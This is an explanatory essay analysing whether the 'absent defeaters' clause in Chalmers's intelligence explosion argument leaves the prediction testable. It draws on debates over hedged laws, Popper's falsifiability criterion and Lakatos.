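# The "absent defeaters" clause in intelligence explosion arguments, and whether it leaves anything to test

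## The argument and its "absent defeaters" clause

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones, until the latest are far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Chalmers turned the idea into a numbered argument in 2010. It concludes that there will be superintelligence within centuries, "absent defeaters", meaning unless something of a certain kind prevents it. Philosophers of science have reason to be wary of this clause, because they have argued for decades over whether a claim with such a qualification still has consequences that anyone could check.

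### From Good's machine to Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good published this reasoning in 1965, before Chalmers. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this would "unquestionably" follow. He also judged it "more probable than not" that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes. That forecast could be checked when the century ended, and no such machine existed.

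In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good took quickly. A machine more intelligent than people can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best they can do, so it can design something better than itself. The same goes for its successor. If each machine does design a better one, the result is a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines. The "absent defeaters" clause is there because a machine that could design a better successor might never do so.

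In place of Good's single term Chalmers uses three labels. AI means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, lies at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person lies beyond a mouse. The labels presuppose that one can compare intelligence across very different systems, which Chalmers grants is open to dispute, and he does not count a mere gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

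1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he argues that AI will probably come from a method that engineers can keep improving, such as a learning algorithm. Human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but he notes that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.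 The third premise repeats Good's reasoning and depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Each line of the argument has a qualification about time as well as the one about defeaters. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades; "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". He calls this conservative, and it is compared with earlier predictions. The novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers's terms are loose, but they can be turned into a deadline. If "centuries" means 300 years and "decades" means 50, the deadline for the conclusion is 400 years after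 2010, in 2410.

Even a deadline centuries away rules out some outcomes. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway, given time. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which would bring people to the level of AI+ at best. He allowed that cultural development is perhaps more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to close the gap within centuries either. The vague timeframe therefore doesn't make the prediction empty, though the "absent defeaters" clause might.

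### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". His defeaters are events or conditions in the world, unlike defeaters in epistemology, which are considerations that undermine someone's justification for a belief. A system manifests a capacity when it exercises it, but it can have a capacity without ever exercising it. For example, a sleeping pianist has the capacity to play the piano but is not manifesting it.

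Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly than as anything that would prevent a singularity, his word for the intelligence explosion. The broader definition would make the conclusion "near-trivial", since it would predict superintelligence unless something prevented it. He thinks the conclusion is strong enough to be interesting under his narrower definition. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci missed this distinction in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where he glossed the clause as "absent anything that may get in the way".

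Chalmers sorts defeaters using a common-sense principle about capacities. Someone who can do a thing, wants to do it enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So when a capacity goes unused, either the circumstances are not favourable enough or the motivation is too weak.

Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, chiefly disasters and resource limits. A nuclear war might set technology back so far that nobody could build AI. Energy might run short, as it does in most of nature's feedback loops, though Chalmers expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters are disinclination and active prevention. AI+ systems might conclude that successors would not serve their interests and decide not to build them, or governments might ban the research and use force to stop it. When Chalmers put this last possibility to cadets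 and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first. He still thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. Any of these defeaters could occur before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

Many things could stop an intelligence explosion without being defeaters. Chalmers sums up the explosion as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation, and defeaters are failures of manifestation only. He calls a failure of self-amplification a structural obstacle, meaning that the capacities themselves are missing or give out. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Higher levels might also be possible but beyond our ability to build, which he calls failure of takeoff, or returns might diminish.

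Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10% gain in intelligence that yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving never stops, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Had every generation gained 10%, the forty-ninth would have reached more than a hundred times the starting level, and a hundredfold is the multiple Chalmers uses as an example of what superintelligence might require. With halving gains, AI++ never arrives, even if there is no war, ban, shortage or reluctance and every machine builds the best successor it can. The third premise is therefore false in that world, even with the "absent defeaters" clause. The case is not exotic, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement", the current term for AI improving AI, to processes whose gains quickly fizzle out as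 well as to explosive ones.

With a correlation obstacle, an ability can still amplify itself, but the abilities people care about don't increase with it. Programming ability might build on itself and rise rapidly while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stayed roughly the same, which would be an explosion of a kind but not a very interesting one.

Much of the recent criticism concerns structure. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which calls Chalmers's argument influential, lists objections including diminishing returns, the difficulty of evaluating improvements, and physical and theoretical limits on self-improvement. Such objections bear on the premises in a way that a forecast of disaster does not. Chalmers's replies to two critics show the difference. Jesse Prinz, a philosopher, suggested that humanity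 may destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons before any singularity. Chalmers replied that perhaps it will, but he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit. The clause didn't answer this objection, so Chalmers pointed out that his definitions require each step to be at least a certain fixed size. He conceded that one could still question whether machines would keep taking steps of that size.

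Chalmers admits in a footnote that the border between defeaters and structural obstacles is unclear for shortages of resources. A shortage may keep a system from using an ability, or it may mean that the system never had the ability. He says this will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for testing the conclusion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports the view of sceptics that new ideas in AI eventually need testing in experiments that use a lot of computing power, so extra machine researchers cannot make up for missing chips. If progress stalled for that reason, a defender could class the shortage as a situational defeater and keep the conclusion, while a critic who agreed on all the facts about the chips could class it as structural and declare the third premise false.

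### What kind of hedge the clause is

A hedge is a qualification saying that a claim holds only if nothing interferes. In economics, for example, when demand for a good rises, its price rises, other things being equal. Philosophers often use the Latin for "other things being equal", *ceteris paribus*. The phrase covers two different requirements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) treats the price law as containing both.

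One requirement is that other things stay constant. Suppose demand for bread rises by a tenth, but new bakeries double the supply in the same month. The price falls, but economists don't count this as a failure of the law, because the law compares markets with the same supply. The other requirement is that interfering factors be absent. Suppose supply does not change, but the government had already fixed the price of a loaf before demand rose. The price control stays constant, yet it still prevents the price from rising, so the law holds only if there is no such control.

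Gerhard Schurz proposed a distinction between comparative hedges, which require other factors to stay constant, and exclusive hedges, which require them to be absent. The law that planets move in ellipses has an exclusive hedge, since it requires that no significant forces other than the sun's be present. In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), Schurz later described the contrast as one between all others "being equal" and all others "being right".

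Chalmers's clause is exclusive, as the word "absent" suggests. Suppose a worldwide ban on building AI+ begins tomorrow and lasts unchanged for five hundred years, and no AI+ appears. Other things are as equal as they could be, but the clause still excludes this case because the ban exists, whether or not it varies. A comparative law also describes how one quantity changes when another goes up or down, whereas Chalmers predicts that a certain kind of system will exist by a certain time, provided that certain defeaters are absent.

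Experimenters can test a comparative law without listing all the other factors. They split a sample at random and change the factor of interest in only one half, so that, apart from chance, the halves differ only in that factor and its effects. The conclusion about AI++ can't be tested this way, because there is only one human history and nobody can split it at random. To know whether the prediction applies to that history, an observer has to find out whether it contains a defeater.

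The issue is the prediction's empirical content, meaning the possible observations that would contradict it. A claim compatible with every possible observation has none. The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who wrote in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that a good scientific theory is a prohibition, and that the more it forbids, the better it is.

Without the clause, and on the dates worked out above, Chalmers's conclusion would be false if 2410 arrived without AI++. With the clause, that would not be enough to refute it, because the conclusion would still stand if a war, a ban or a general loss of interest had prevented AI++. This raises the question of what observation would refute it.

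## The dilemma: false without the hedge, trivial with it

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty with scientific laws, many of which have exceptions. A single exception makes such a law false unless it is hedged, but once it is hedged, it can be hard to think of anything that would count against it. Marc Lange (1993) stated this as a dilemma in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a central challenge for every theory of hedged laws.

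### Lange's dilemma

One of Lange's examples is a heated metal bar. According to the law of thermal expansion, a bar of length L that warms by T degrees grows by k × L × T, where k is a constant for the metal. For steel, k is about 0.000012 per degree Celsius, so a one-metre bar that warms by 100 degrees should grow by about 1.2 millimetres. If someone is hammering the bar inward at one end, it may grow by less. The dilemma follows in five steps:

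1. A law describes a regularity, so a single exception makes it false.
2. Without a hedge, many familiar laws have exceptions, like the hammered bar.
3. Nobody can list every factor that would produce an exception, so the hedge has to use a general phrase, such as "if nothing interferes".
4. The general phrase leaves open which factors count as interference, so the hedged law describes no definite regularity.
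5. So many familiar laws are either false or empty.

Lange supports the third step by trying to complete the list of exclusions for the bar. Suppose the law excludes hammering. A rigid casing on four of the bar's six sides would also make the prediction wrong. And some hammering is harmless, because gentle taps on a bar on a frictionless surface would push it along without compressing it. So the exclusions need exceptions, and the list seems to have no end. Someone who resorts to "in the absence of other relevant factors" has, in effect, claimed only that the formula holds when it holds.

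*Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) illustrates the dilemma with the economic law that rising demand raises the price. Even with supply held constant, the unhedged law is very probably false. Sellers may not know that demand has risen, buyers may behave irrationally in large numbers, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. An economist can add an exception for each, but there will always be another. If the economist instead writes "so long as nothing interferes", the law threatens to become the triviality that "price will increase unless it doesn't". Suppose demand for umbrellas rises in a hundred towns and the price rises in none of them. A defender who treats the lack of a price rise as sufficient evidence of interference can excuse all hundred cases.

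Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, traces the trouble to leaving "interfering factor" unspecified. If it means any factor that makes the law false, the hedged law amounts to the claim that the relation holds unless it does not. He adds a matching dilemma about evidence. Observations will almost certainly go against the law without the hedge, but apparently never can with it. A narrower notion of interference might avoid both problems.

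Lange himself doesn't think hedged laws are empty. He contrasts them with the claim of someone who says she can run a four-minute mile. She tries, fails, and explains that she meant "except on this track". She fails again and adds an exception for sunny Tuesdays in March. Soon it is clear that she will never admit to having committed herself to anything. Physicists who hedge the law of thermal expansion, by contrast, agree in advance on what counts as interference, such as a hammer but not the day of the week. They don't have to write all of this down, and Lange thinks they never could, because people can follow a written rule only if they already have some understanding of how to apply it. So he rejects the fourth step. He also gives up the first, because he thinks that stating a law means endorsing certain inferences, which can be sound policy even where the regularity has exceptions.

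*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) returns to the runner, now called Jones, who excludes muddy tracks, a hurt leg, "or something like that". The phrase is open-ended but not meaningless, since a strong headwind would slow any runner and so is plainly something like a muddy track. But when Jones fails on a good track and in good health, and then claims that the third Sunday in March is relevantly like mud, the phrase no longer has a definite meaning. The case yields a usable test, which is whether people can justify calling a factor disturbing without first finding out whether the prediction came true. Mud passes because any spectator could have pointed to it before the start, whereas Jones had no reason to blame the date until the stopwatch had passed four minutes.

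Earman and Roberts worried that a whole scientific community might quietly change what it counts as interference to accommodate new data. Lange answers that explicit conditions don't guarantee against this either, because a community can reinterpret them just as quietly. That is true, but later readers can at least check a suspect excuse against written conditions. This matters more for Chalmers's prediction than for the expansion of metals, because if the deadline is 2410, nobody who shared a tacit understanding of the hedge in 2010 will be alive to apply it.

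### Why Hempel's provisos are a different problem

Lange credits the dilemma to the philosopher Carl Hempel but admits that Hempel never explicitly poses it. *Provisoes* (Hempel, 1988) is instead about what it takes to get a prediction from a theory that needs no hedge.

Hempel's main example is a bar magnet. A physicist breaks it in two and hangs the halves close together on long threads at the same height. The physicist predicts from the theory of magnetism that the halves will swing into a straight line. A strong magnetic field in the room could turn them parallel to each other instead, and a draught could spoil the result. Neither would show that the theory is false, because it doesn't specify what else is in the room. To get the prediction, the physicist has to assume that nothing else is turning the halves. Hempel calls such an assumption a proviso. It is part of a particular application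 of the theory, not the theory itself.

The length of the list doesn't trouble Hempel much either. When astronomers apply Newton's mechanics to two stars that orbit each other, they assume that no other force is acting on them. They can state this in one sentence by saying that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. That excludes magnetism, friction and radiation pressure, and even the angelic and diabolic influences that Hempel mentions. He is troubled instead that the sentence contains the word "force", a term of the theory, so observations described in ordinary language will not normally be enough to derive a prediction. Earman and Roberts stress the contrast with Lange, whose hedges are there to save a law from being false. Hempel's laws are meant to hold without exception, and his provisos are conditions for using them.

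Chalmers's argument has both kinds of qualification. The words "absent defeaters" are part of his premises and conclusion, which he would not assert without them, so Lange's dilemma applies. But anyone who wants the plain forecast that AI++ will exist by 2410 must also assume that no defeater will occur, and that is a proviso in Hempel's sense. Chalmers concedes that considerations internal to AI cannot exclude defeaters, much as nothing in Newton's theory excludes a magnetic field. This does not harm his argument, because having to check whether a theory's conditions hold doesn't make the theory empty, though it would be empty if nobody could tell what to check for.

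### Definite and indefinite hedges

A definite hedge excludes particular interfering factors that someone could list in full. An indefinite hedge excludes all interfering factors, whatever they are. Only an indefinite hedge could make a claim empty, because replacing a definite one with its full conditions gives an ordinary claim that is true or false.

Whether a hedge can be spelled out can depend on vocabulary. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that Lange's list for the metal bar looks endless only because he avoids the terms of physics. They say the law holds if there are no external boundary stresses on the bar, meaning that nothing is pushing or pulling on its surface. That phrase covers the hammer, the rigid casing and devices nobody has thought of yet. They call such a hedge lazy, because people could spell it out but don't bother. The Stanford Encyclopedia's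 example of an indefinite hedge is the one in "birds can fly, if nothing interferes". A bird may have a broken wing or oil on its feathers, or it may be a penguin, and no short phrase covers all such cases except "whatever stops a bird from flying".

Earman and colleagues also distinguish two reasons nobody can spell out a hedge. People may not yet know the conditions, in which case they need more research rather than more philosophy. Or the conditions may form an indefinitely large set, so even perfect knowledge would not help. Someone who can't yet say what might stop machines from building better machines could be in either position.

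Lange doubts that technical terms make a hedge more explicit. His example is the chemical law that a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms, so the ratio of chromium to oxygen by mass can differ by a factor of five between samples. A chemist can hedge the law by excluding compounds "like ruby" or by excluding "network solids". Lange thinks the technical term adds nothing for a chemist who already understands how a compound must resemble ruby to be excluded.

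Whoever is right about that, in both examples people can find out whether the exclusion applies before they know whether the prediction succeeded. A chemist can work out from the structure of the mineral olivine that it is like ruby in the relevant way, without first weighing the elements in different samples. An engineer can put a sensor at the end of the bar and detect a push without measuring how much the bar has grown.

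Chalmers's definition of a defeater is closer to "external boundary stresses" than to a list, because it is a general description that covers events nobody has foreseen. But unlike an external stress, an unused capacity can't be detected by a sensor. The hedge works much like a definite one only if people can recognise defeaters by some sign other than the absence of AI++. Otherwise it is indefinite, however precise the wording looks.

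### Pigliucci's charge and Chalmers's definition

Without the clause, Chalmers's conclusion is that there will be AI++ by 2410. The dilemma is milder here than for the price law, because nobody knows this forecast to be false or can produce a counterexample before the deadline. But Chalmers is not prepared to assert it, since one sufficiently destructive war could falsify it. With the clause, the conclusion risks being trivial.

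Massimo Pigliucci made that accusation after hearing Chalmers give a talk at the City University of New York in 2009. By his account, when a questioner asked what the defeaters were, Chalmers said they were pretty much anything that humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci wrote that if so, and if nobody classifies and analyzes the defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". His wording is imprecise, since Chalmers's defeaters are events that prevent X from happening rather than proofs that X is false, but the accusation still holds. Earman and Roberts make the same accusation against the claim that a price will increase unless it doesn't.

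Chalmers replies to this objection in his 2010 paper, without naming a critic, by defining a defeater more narrowly and contrasting this with a broader definition that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He also divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones, which is the kind of classification Pigliucci had asked for.

Jones could sort everything that might slow a runner into weather, injuries and miscellaneous, and the boast would still be empty, so classifying defeaters is not enough to give the claim content. Chalmers's definition helps because it excludes structural obstacles. Diminishing returns would presumably count as a defeater under the answer that Pigliucci reports, since they are one of the things that nature could throw at AI, but they do not count under the definition in the paper. Pigliucci's charge is therefore sound against what he says he heard, but not,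 as it stands, against what Chalmers published.

### What three definitions of a defeater rule out

There are three ways to define a defeater, and they differ in what they forbid:

- On the catch-all definition, a defeater is whatever prevents AI++.
- On the capacity definition, which is Chalmers's own, it is whatever stops systems from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems.
- On a closed list, it is one of a fixed set of events, written down in advance.

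Suppose the list of defeaters has only two entries, nuclear war and a worldwide ban on AI research, and that no AI++ has been built by 2410. Each row of the table gives a possible reason and assumes it is the only one.

| Why there is no AI++ by 2410 | Catch-all definition | Capacity definition | Closed list (war, ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war destroys the chip industry | Prediction stands | Prediction stands | Prediction stands |
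| AI+ systems could build better successors but decide not to | Prediction stands | Prediction stands | Prediction false |
| Chips run short and progress stalls | Prediction stands | Disputed | Prediction false |
| Returns diminish although every machine builds the best successor it can | Prediction stands | Prediction false | Prediction false |
| Nobody can find out why | Prediction stands | Undecided | Prediction false |

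Under the catch-all definition, the prediction stands in every row. Chalmers's word "near-trivial" fits because the claim is not quite a tautology. It would be false if AI++ failed to appear and nothing accounted for the failure. But Pigliucci's charge holds against this version, because nobody could observe such a case. Investigators who found no cause would conclude that they had not looked hard enough, and a defender could always agree with them.

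The capacity definition does better. It gives the claim some content in principle, since a world of diminishing returns would make the prediction false. But it remains to be shown that people living in such a world could recognise it. Suppose that a line of AI+ systems reaches its seventh generation and no eighth ever appears. The seventh generation may have lacked the ability to build anything better, or it may have had the ability and not used it. If the missing eighth generation is the only evidence, it fits both explanations.

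Lange's test gives mixed results here. A nuclear war passes easily, because observers could identify it as a defeater on the day it happened, whatever became of AI afterwards. A ban on AI research also passes, if there are signs that anyone enforces it. A chip shortage does badly, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it is a defeater, and Lange's defence of hedged laws relies on researchers agreeing about such cases.

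A defender could cite the machines' reluctance with or without evidence of it beyond the outcome itself. If AI+ systems had argued for years against building successors, or if their designers had trained them not to, there would be such evidence of a motivational defeater. But a defender who is already convinced that the machines had the capacity can use Chalmers's common-sense principle about capacities to infer that they lacked motivation or favourable circumstances, without investigating either. Jones's boast about running was also a claim about a capacity, so he could have defended it just as well by saying "I could have done it but didn't feel like it" as by making excuses about dates.

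With a closed list of defeaters, the prediction rules out the most outcomes. Pigliucci's charge doesn't apply to this version, because anyone can read the list and each entry is an event that people could recognise. The risk is that the prediction is false. An unlisted event, such as a solar storm that wrecked the world's electronics for generations, would falsify it even if every machine had been able and willing to build a better one. No one has yet shown that a list can be made long enough for the prediction to be believable. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers mentions "certain specific defeating conditions", which sounds like a list, but he then gives the capacity definition again. In his 2010 paper, he says only what potential defeaters "include", which leaves the list open.

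### One prediction and many instances

The debate over hedges is mostly about laws, which have many instances, whereas Chalmers's conclusion about AI++ is a single prediction. Suppose demand rises in 1,000 markets and the price rises in 950 of them. Of the 50 failures, 40 occur in the 60 markets with price controls. Prices then failed to rise in two thirds of the markets with controls and in about 1% of the others. Someone who had never heard of price controls could learn from these figures that they interfere, and the ten unexplained failures would count little against the law. Chalmers's conclusion can be tested only once in human history. If it fails, there will be no other cases to show whether the suspected defeater usually has that effect.

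Large numbers of instances also let scientists tolerate failures they can't explain. Hempel describes the dispute between the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft. Millikan had measured the charges on tiny oil drops and concluded that every charge was a whole multiple of one smallest unit. Ehrenhaft ran similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust might have settled on the drops, that they might have evaporated or that the batteries might have weakened. Ehrenhaft took great pains to exclude such disturbances and still got deviant results, and nobody has fully determined why. Physicists sided with Millikan because his ideas held up in quite different applications, while Ehrenhaft's results were not generally reproducible. Hempel warns that scientists can't make a general policy of blaming unspecified disturbances, since a theory defended that way would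 lose all predictive force. They could make an exception here because Millikan's ideas had succeeded elsewhere, but a defender of the prediction about AI++ would have no other successes to cite.

Lange's later defence of hedged laws doesn't apply to the conclusion either. He points out that scientists discovered Boyle's law, by which the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, before they knew about most of the molecular effects that cause departures from it. The law was good enough for their purposes because these effects were small or rare in the cases that concerned them. A law can be reliable in this sense without being strictly true, but a forecast of a single outcome, such as AI++ existing by 2410, can't.

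The reasoning behind the third premise, however, has the form of a hedged law, which says that every case of one kind is followed by a case of another if nothing interferes. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁, its successor AI₂, and so on, and claims that for every n, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁. To answer the worry that no such claim could hold forever, he allows it to be restricted to, for example, the first hundred generations.

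Both halves of the dilemma apply almost fully to this premise. Without the hedge, it would be false if even one generation out of the hundred had no better successor, for any reason. With the catch-all hedge, it is trivial, because any failure to build a better successor counts as a defeater. Chalmers's argument for the premise combines a definition with a substantive claim. By definition, a system manifests its capacities when there are no defeaters. The substantive claim is the proportionality thesis, which ties gains in intelligence to gains in design ability. Evidence can bear only on the thesis, since no observation could count against a definition.

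Observers could also compare how different developers' machines progress from one generation to the next. Suppose twenty developers each have their own line of machines, and twelve of them lose their supply of chips. If only those twelve lines stall at the fifth generation, the shortage is the likely cause. If all twenty stall there, the machines have probably reached the limit of their ability to design better successors. Economists can make the same kind of comparison between markets with and without price controls.

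The steps are still less independent than markets. If the price fails to rise in a market this year, that market can be tested again next year. But a generation that builds nothing better leaves no successor to test, and if there is only one line of machines and it stops for good, the remaining steps never take place. A single line therefore has to succeed at every step, whereas a few bad readings would not refute Boyle's law.

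## Falsifiability: what could count against the hedged prediction

A prediction that gets only one test can still be risky. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that light bends as it passes the sun, so a star close to the sun's edge should appear slightly out of place. During the eclipse of 1919, when the moon blocked the glare, Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars and found the shift. The risk impressed Popper, then a student in Vienna. Photographs with the stars in their usual places would have refuted the theory, and before Einstein everybody would have expected such photographs.

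### Popper's criterion

Popper knew of other theories that carried no such risk. He once told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper also gives the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both acts by feelings of inferiority, because the first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that the theory would fail to explain, which its admirers counted in its favour but he came to see as a weakness.

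Popper's criterion is that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable event would refute it. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) defines a statement as falsifiable if and only if it has at least one potential falsifier, meaning a description of an observable event that would contradict it. The event only has to be logically possible. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan might have stood in front of a certain statue in Vienna on the morning of 16 May 1934, even though none did. "All human actions are selfish" is not falsifiable, because anyone who believes it can attribute an act of generosity to a hidden selfish motive.

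A defender of Chalmers's prediction could use hidden motives in the same way. Even if AI+ systems worked on a better successor for fifty years and never produced one, despite having all the chips and energy they asked for, the defender could suppose that the systems were secretly unwilling.

To block such moves, Popper asks anyone who calls a theory empirical to describe some observations that would make them give it up. Chalmers does this only in part. By his definitions, diminishing returns would refute the third premise, but he doesn't describe how people could tell diminishing returns from reluctance.

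### A missing date and an open-ended hedge

No amount of waiting can refute the claim that there will be AI++ if the claim gives no date. If none exists in 2410, one may still appear in 2411. Popper gives a similar example, the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. Someone could verify this claim by performing the right ceremony, but a failed attempt wouldn't refute it, because the right ceremony may be one that nobody has tried. Even if a ceremony worked once and failed the next time, he adds, the performers might have left out an essential detail without noticing.

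That last excuse works like an indefinite hedge. A date puts a limit on the waiting, but it doesn't stop a defender from blaming a missed deadline on a defeater that nobody noticed. With both a date and the clause, Chalmers's prediction amounts to the claim that by 2410 either AI++ will exist or a defeater will have occurred. To refute it, people would have to establish three things:

1. The date has passed.
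2. There is no AI++.
3. No defeater occurred.

The first is easy once everyone agrees on what "centuries" means. Chalmers makes the second easier by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour, so observers don't have to settle whether a machine is conscious or really understands anything.

The third is harder to establish, though it isn't always difficult to show that something did not happen. Historians know there was no nuclear war between 1950 and 2000 because they know what one would have looked like and what traces it would have left. They could not establish that nothing at all held back a particular technology in those years.

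If the prediction excluded only twenty named defeaters, investigators in 2410 could refute it by ruling out all twenty, but if it excluded defeaters in general, a defender could always propose a twenty-first. A refutation also requires that no great war or long ban comes before AI++ does. If one does, people will never find out whether the prediction would have held without it.

### Prediction, prophecy and rescue

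Popper distinguished conditional scientific predictions from unconditional historical prophecies. An economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trading. Scientists can sometimes make unconditional predictions too, but only by showing that the conditions hold, as when a doctor diagnoses scarlet fever and predicts a rash. Popper thought they could do this over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because empty space isolates the solar system from outside interference. Human society isn't isolated in this way, and the most striking events in its history don't repeat.

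"AI++ will exist by 2410" is a prophecy in Popper's sense. Chalmers avoids making it by adding "absent defeaters", and to that extent Popper's distinction favours hedging. But the clause gives people much less to look for than the economist's conditions, such as price controls and empty shelves, which anyone can check for before there is a black market.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict history so far as it depends on new knowledge, because people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. In a passage quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allows that social scientists can still test their theories with conditional predictions. The arrival of AI depends on new knowledge. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the biggest bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still thought human-level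 AI was more likely than not before 2100, although he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

People can have good reason to expect a discovery without knowing its details, so Popper's argument weakens such a forecast less than it seems to. Chemists expected to find an element with atomic number 72 because the periodic table had a gap for it, and they eventually found hafnium. Chalmers expects AI because human brains already do what AI would have to do.

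Popper criticized Marx's followers for how they responded when predictions failed. Marx's account of the coming social revolution was testable, and in Popper's view events falsified it. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper says such a rescue is always possible, but it destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific status. He compares it to the soothsayer's trick of making predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

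The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that Popper accepted that scientists can keep a theory after failed predictions when no rival predicts better. But any revision has to aim at new predictions that could also fail. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it, worked out where that planet should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. That search could have found nothing, whereas someone who says in 2410 that some defeater must have intervened, without saying which, makes no new prediction that could fail.

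Chalmers included the clause from the start, so it is not itself a rescue after the fact. But its wording is open enough that a defender could later rescue the prediction without changing a word of it, by counting more things as disasters or as disinclination.

Experts do defend failed forecasts in this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to predict political events and went back to them afterwards. Many of those who had been wrong kept the theories behind their forecasts. Some blamed an outside shock or argued that the conditions for the forecast had never held. Others said that the event had nearly happened or was merely late. Calling the event late removes the forecast's date, and blaming an outside shock adds a hedge. Such a defence may be correct, since some shocks are real. But a forecaster who considers shocks only after a failure is not applying the same standard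 to successes, some of which may also have been luck.

### Lakatos on respectable theories

Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos argued that a strict demand for refutability would condemn the best theories in physics. He imagines a physicist before Einstein who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a larger telescope and see nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. The physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. The physicist then proposes another explanation or everyone forgets the matter, and no one ever regards Newton's theory as refuted.

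Lakatos concluded that some scientific theories rule out an event only if no other factor influences it, including hidden factors in a distant part of the universe. A planet that strays from its predicted path contradicts only the theory combined with the assumption that nothing else is affecting it, and a physicist can always drop that assumption. He thought this was normal in science. "All swans are white" is a mere curiosity unless it means that being a swan causes whiteness. If it does, a black swan may show only that another cause was also operating. He directed the argument at a crude falsificationism, according to which facts can prove theories false, and credited Popper with a subtler view.

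If Lakatos is right, Chalmers is in good company, since "absent defeaters" spells out a condition that physicists usually leave unsaid.

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper answers critics of this kind by separating two senses of "falsifiable". In the logical sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation contradicts it. In the practical sense, it is falsifiable if someone could prove conclusively that it is false, and he says he always denied that any empirical theory meets this second standard. He adds that scientists shouldn't take the remaining uncertainty too seriously.

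His example is J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, which spread the positive charge over the whole atom. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at very thin gold leaf and found that about one in 20,000 bounced back. Ernest Rutherford compared this to a fifteen-inch shell rebounding from tissue paper. Rutherford and Niels Bohr treated Thomson's model as refuted and looked for a better one, even though the result did not make the model logically impossible.

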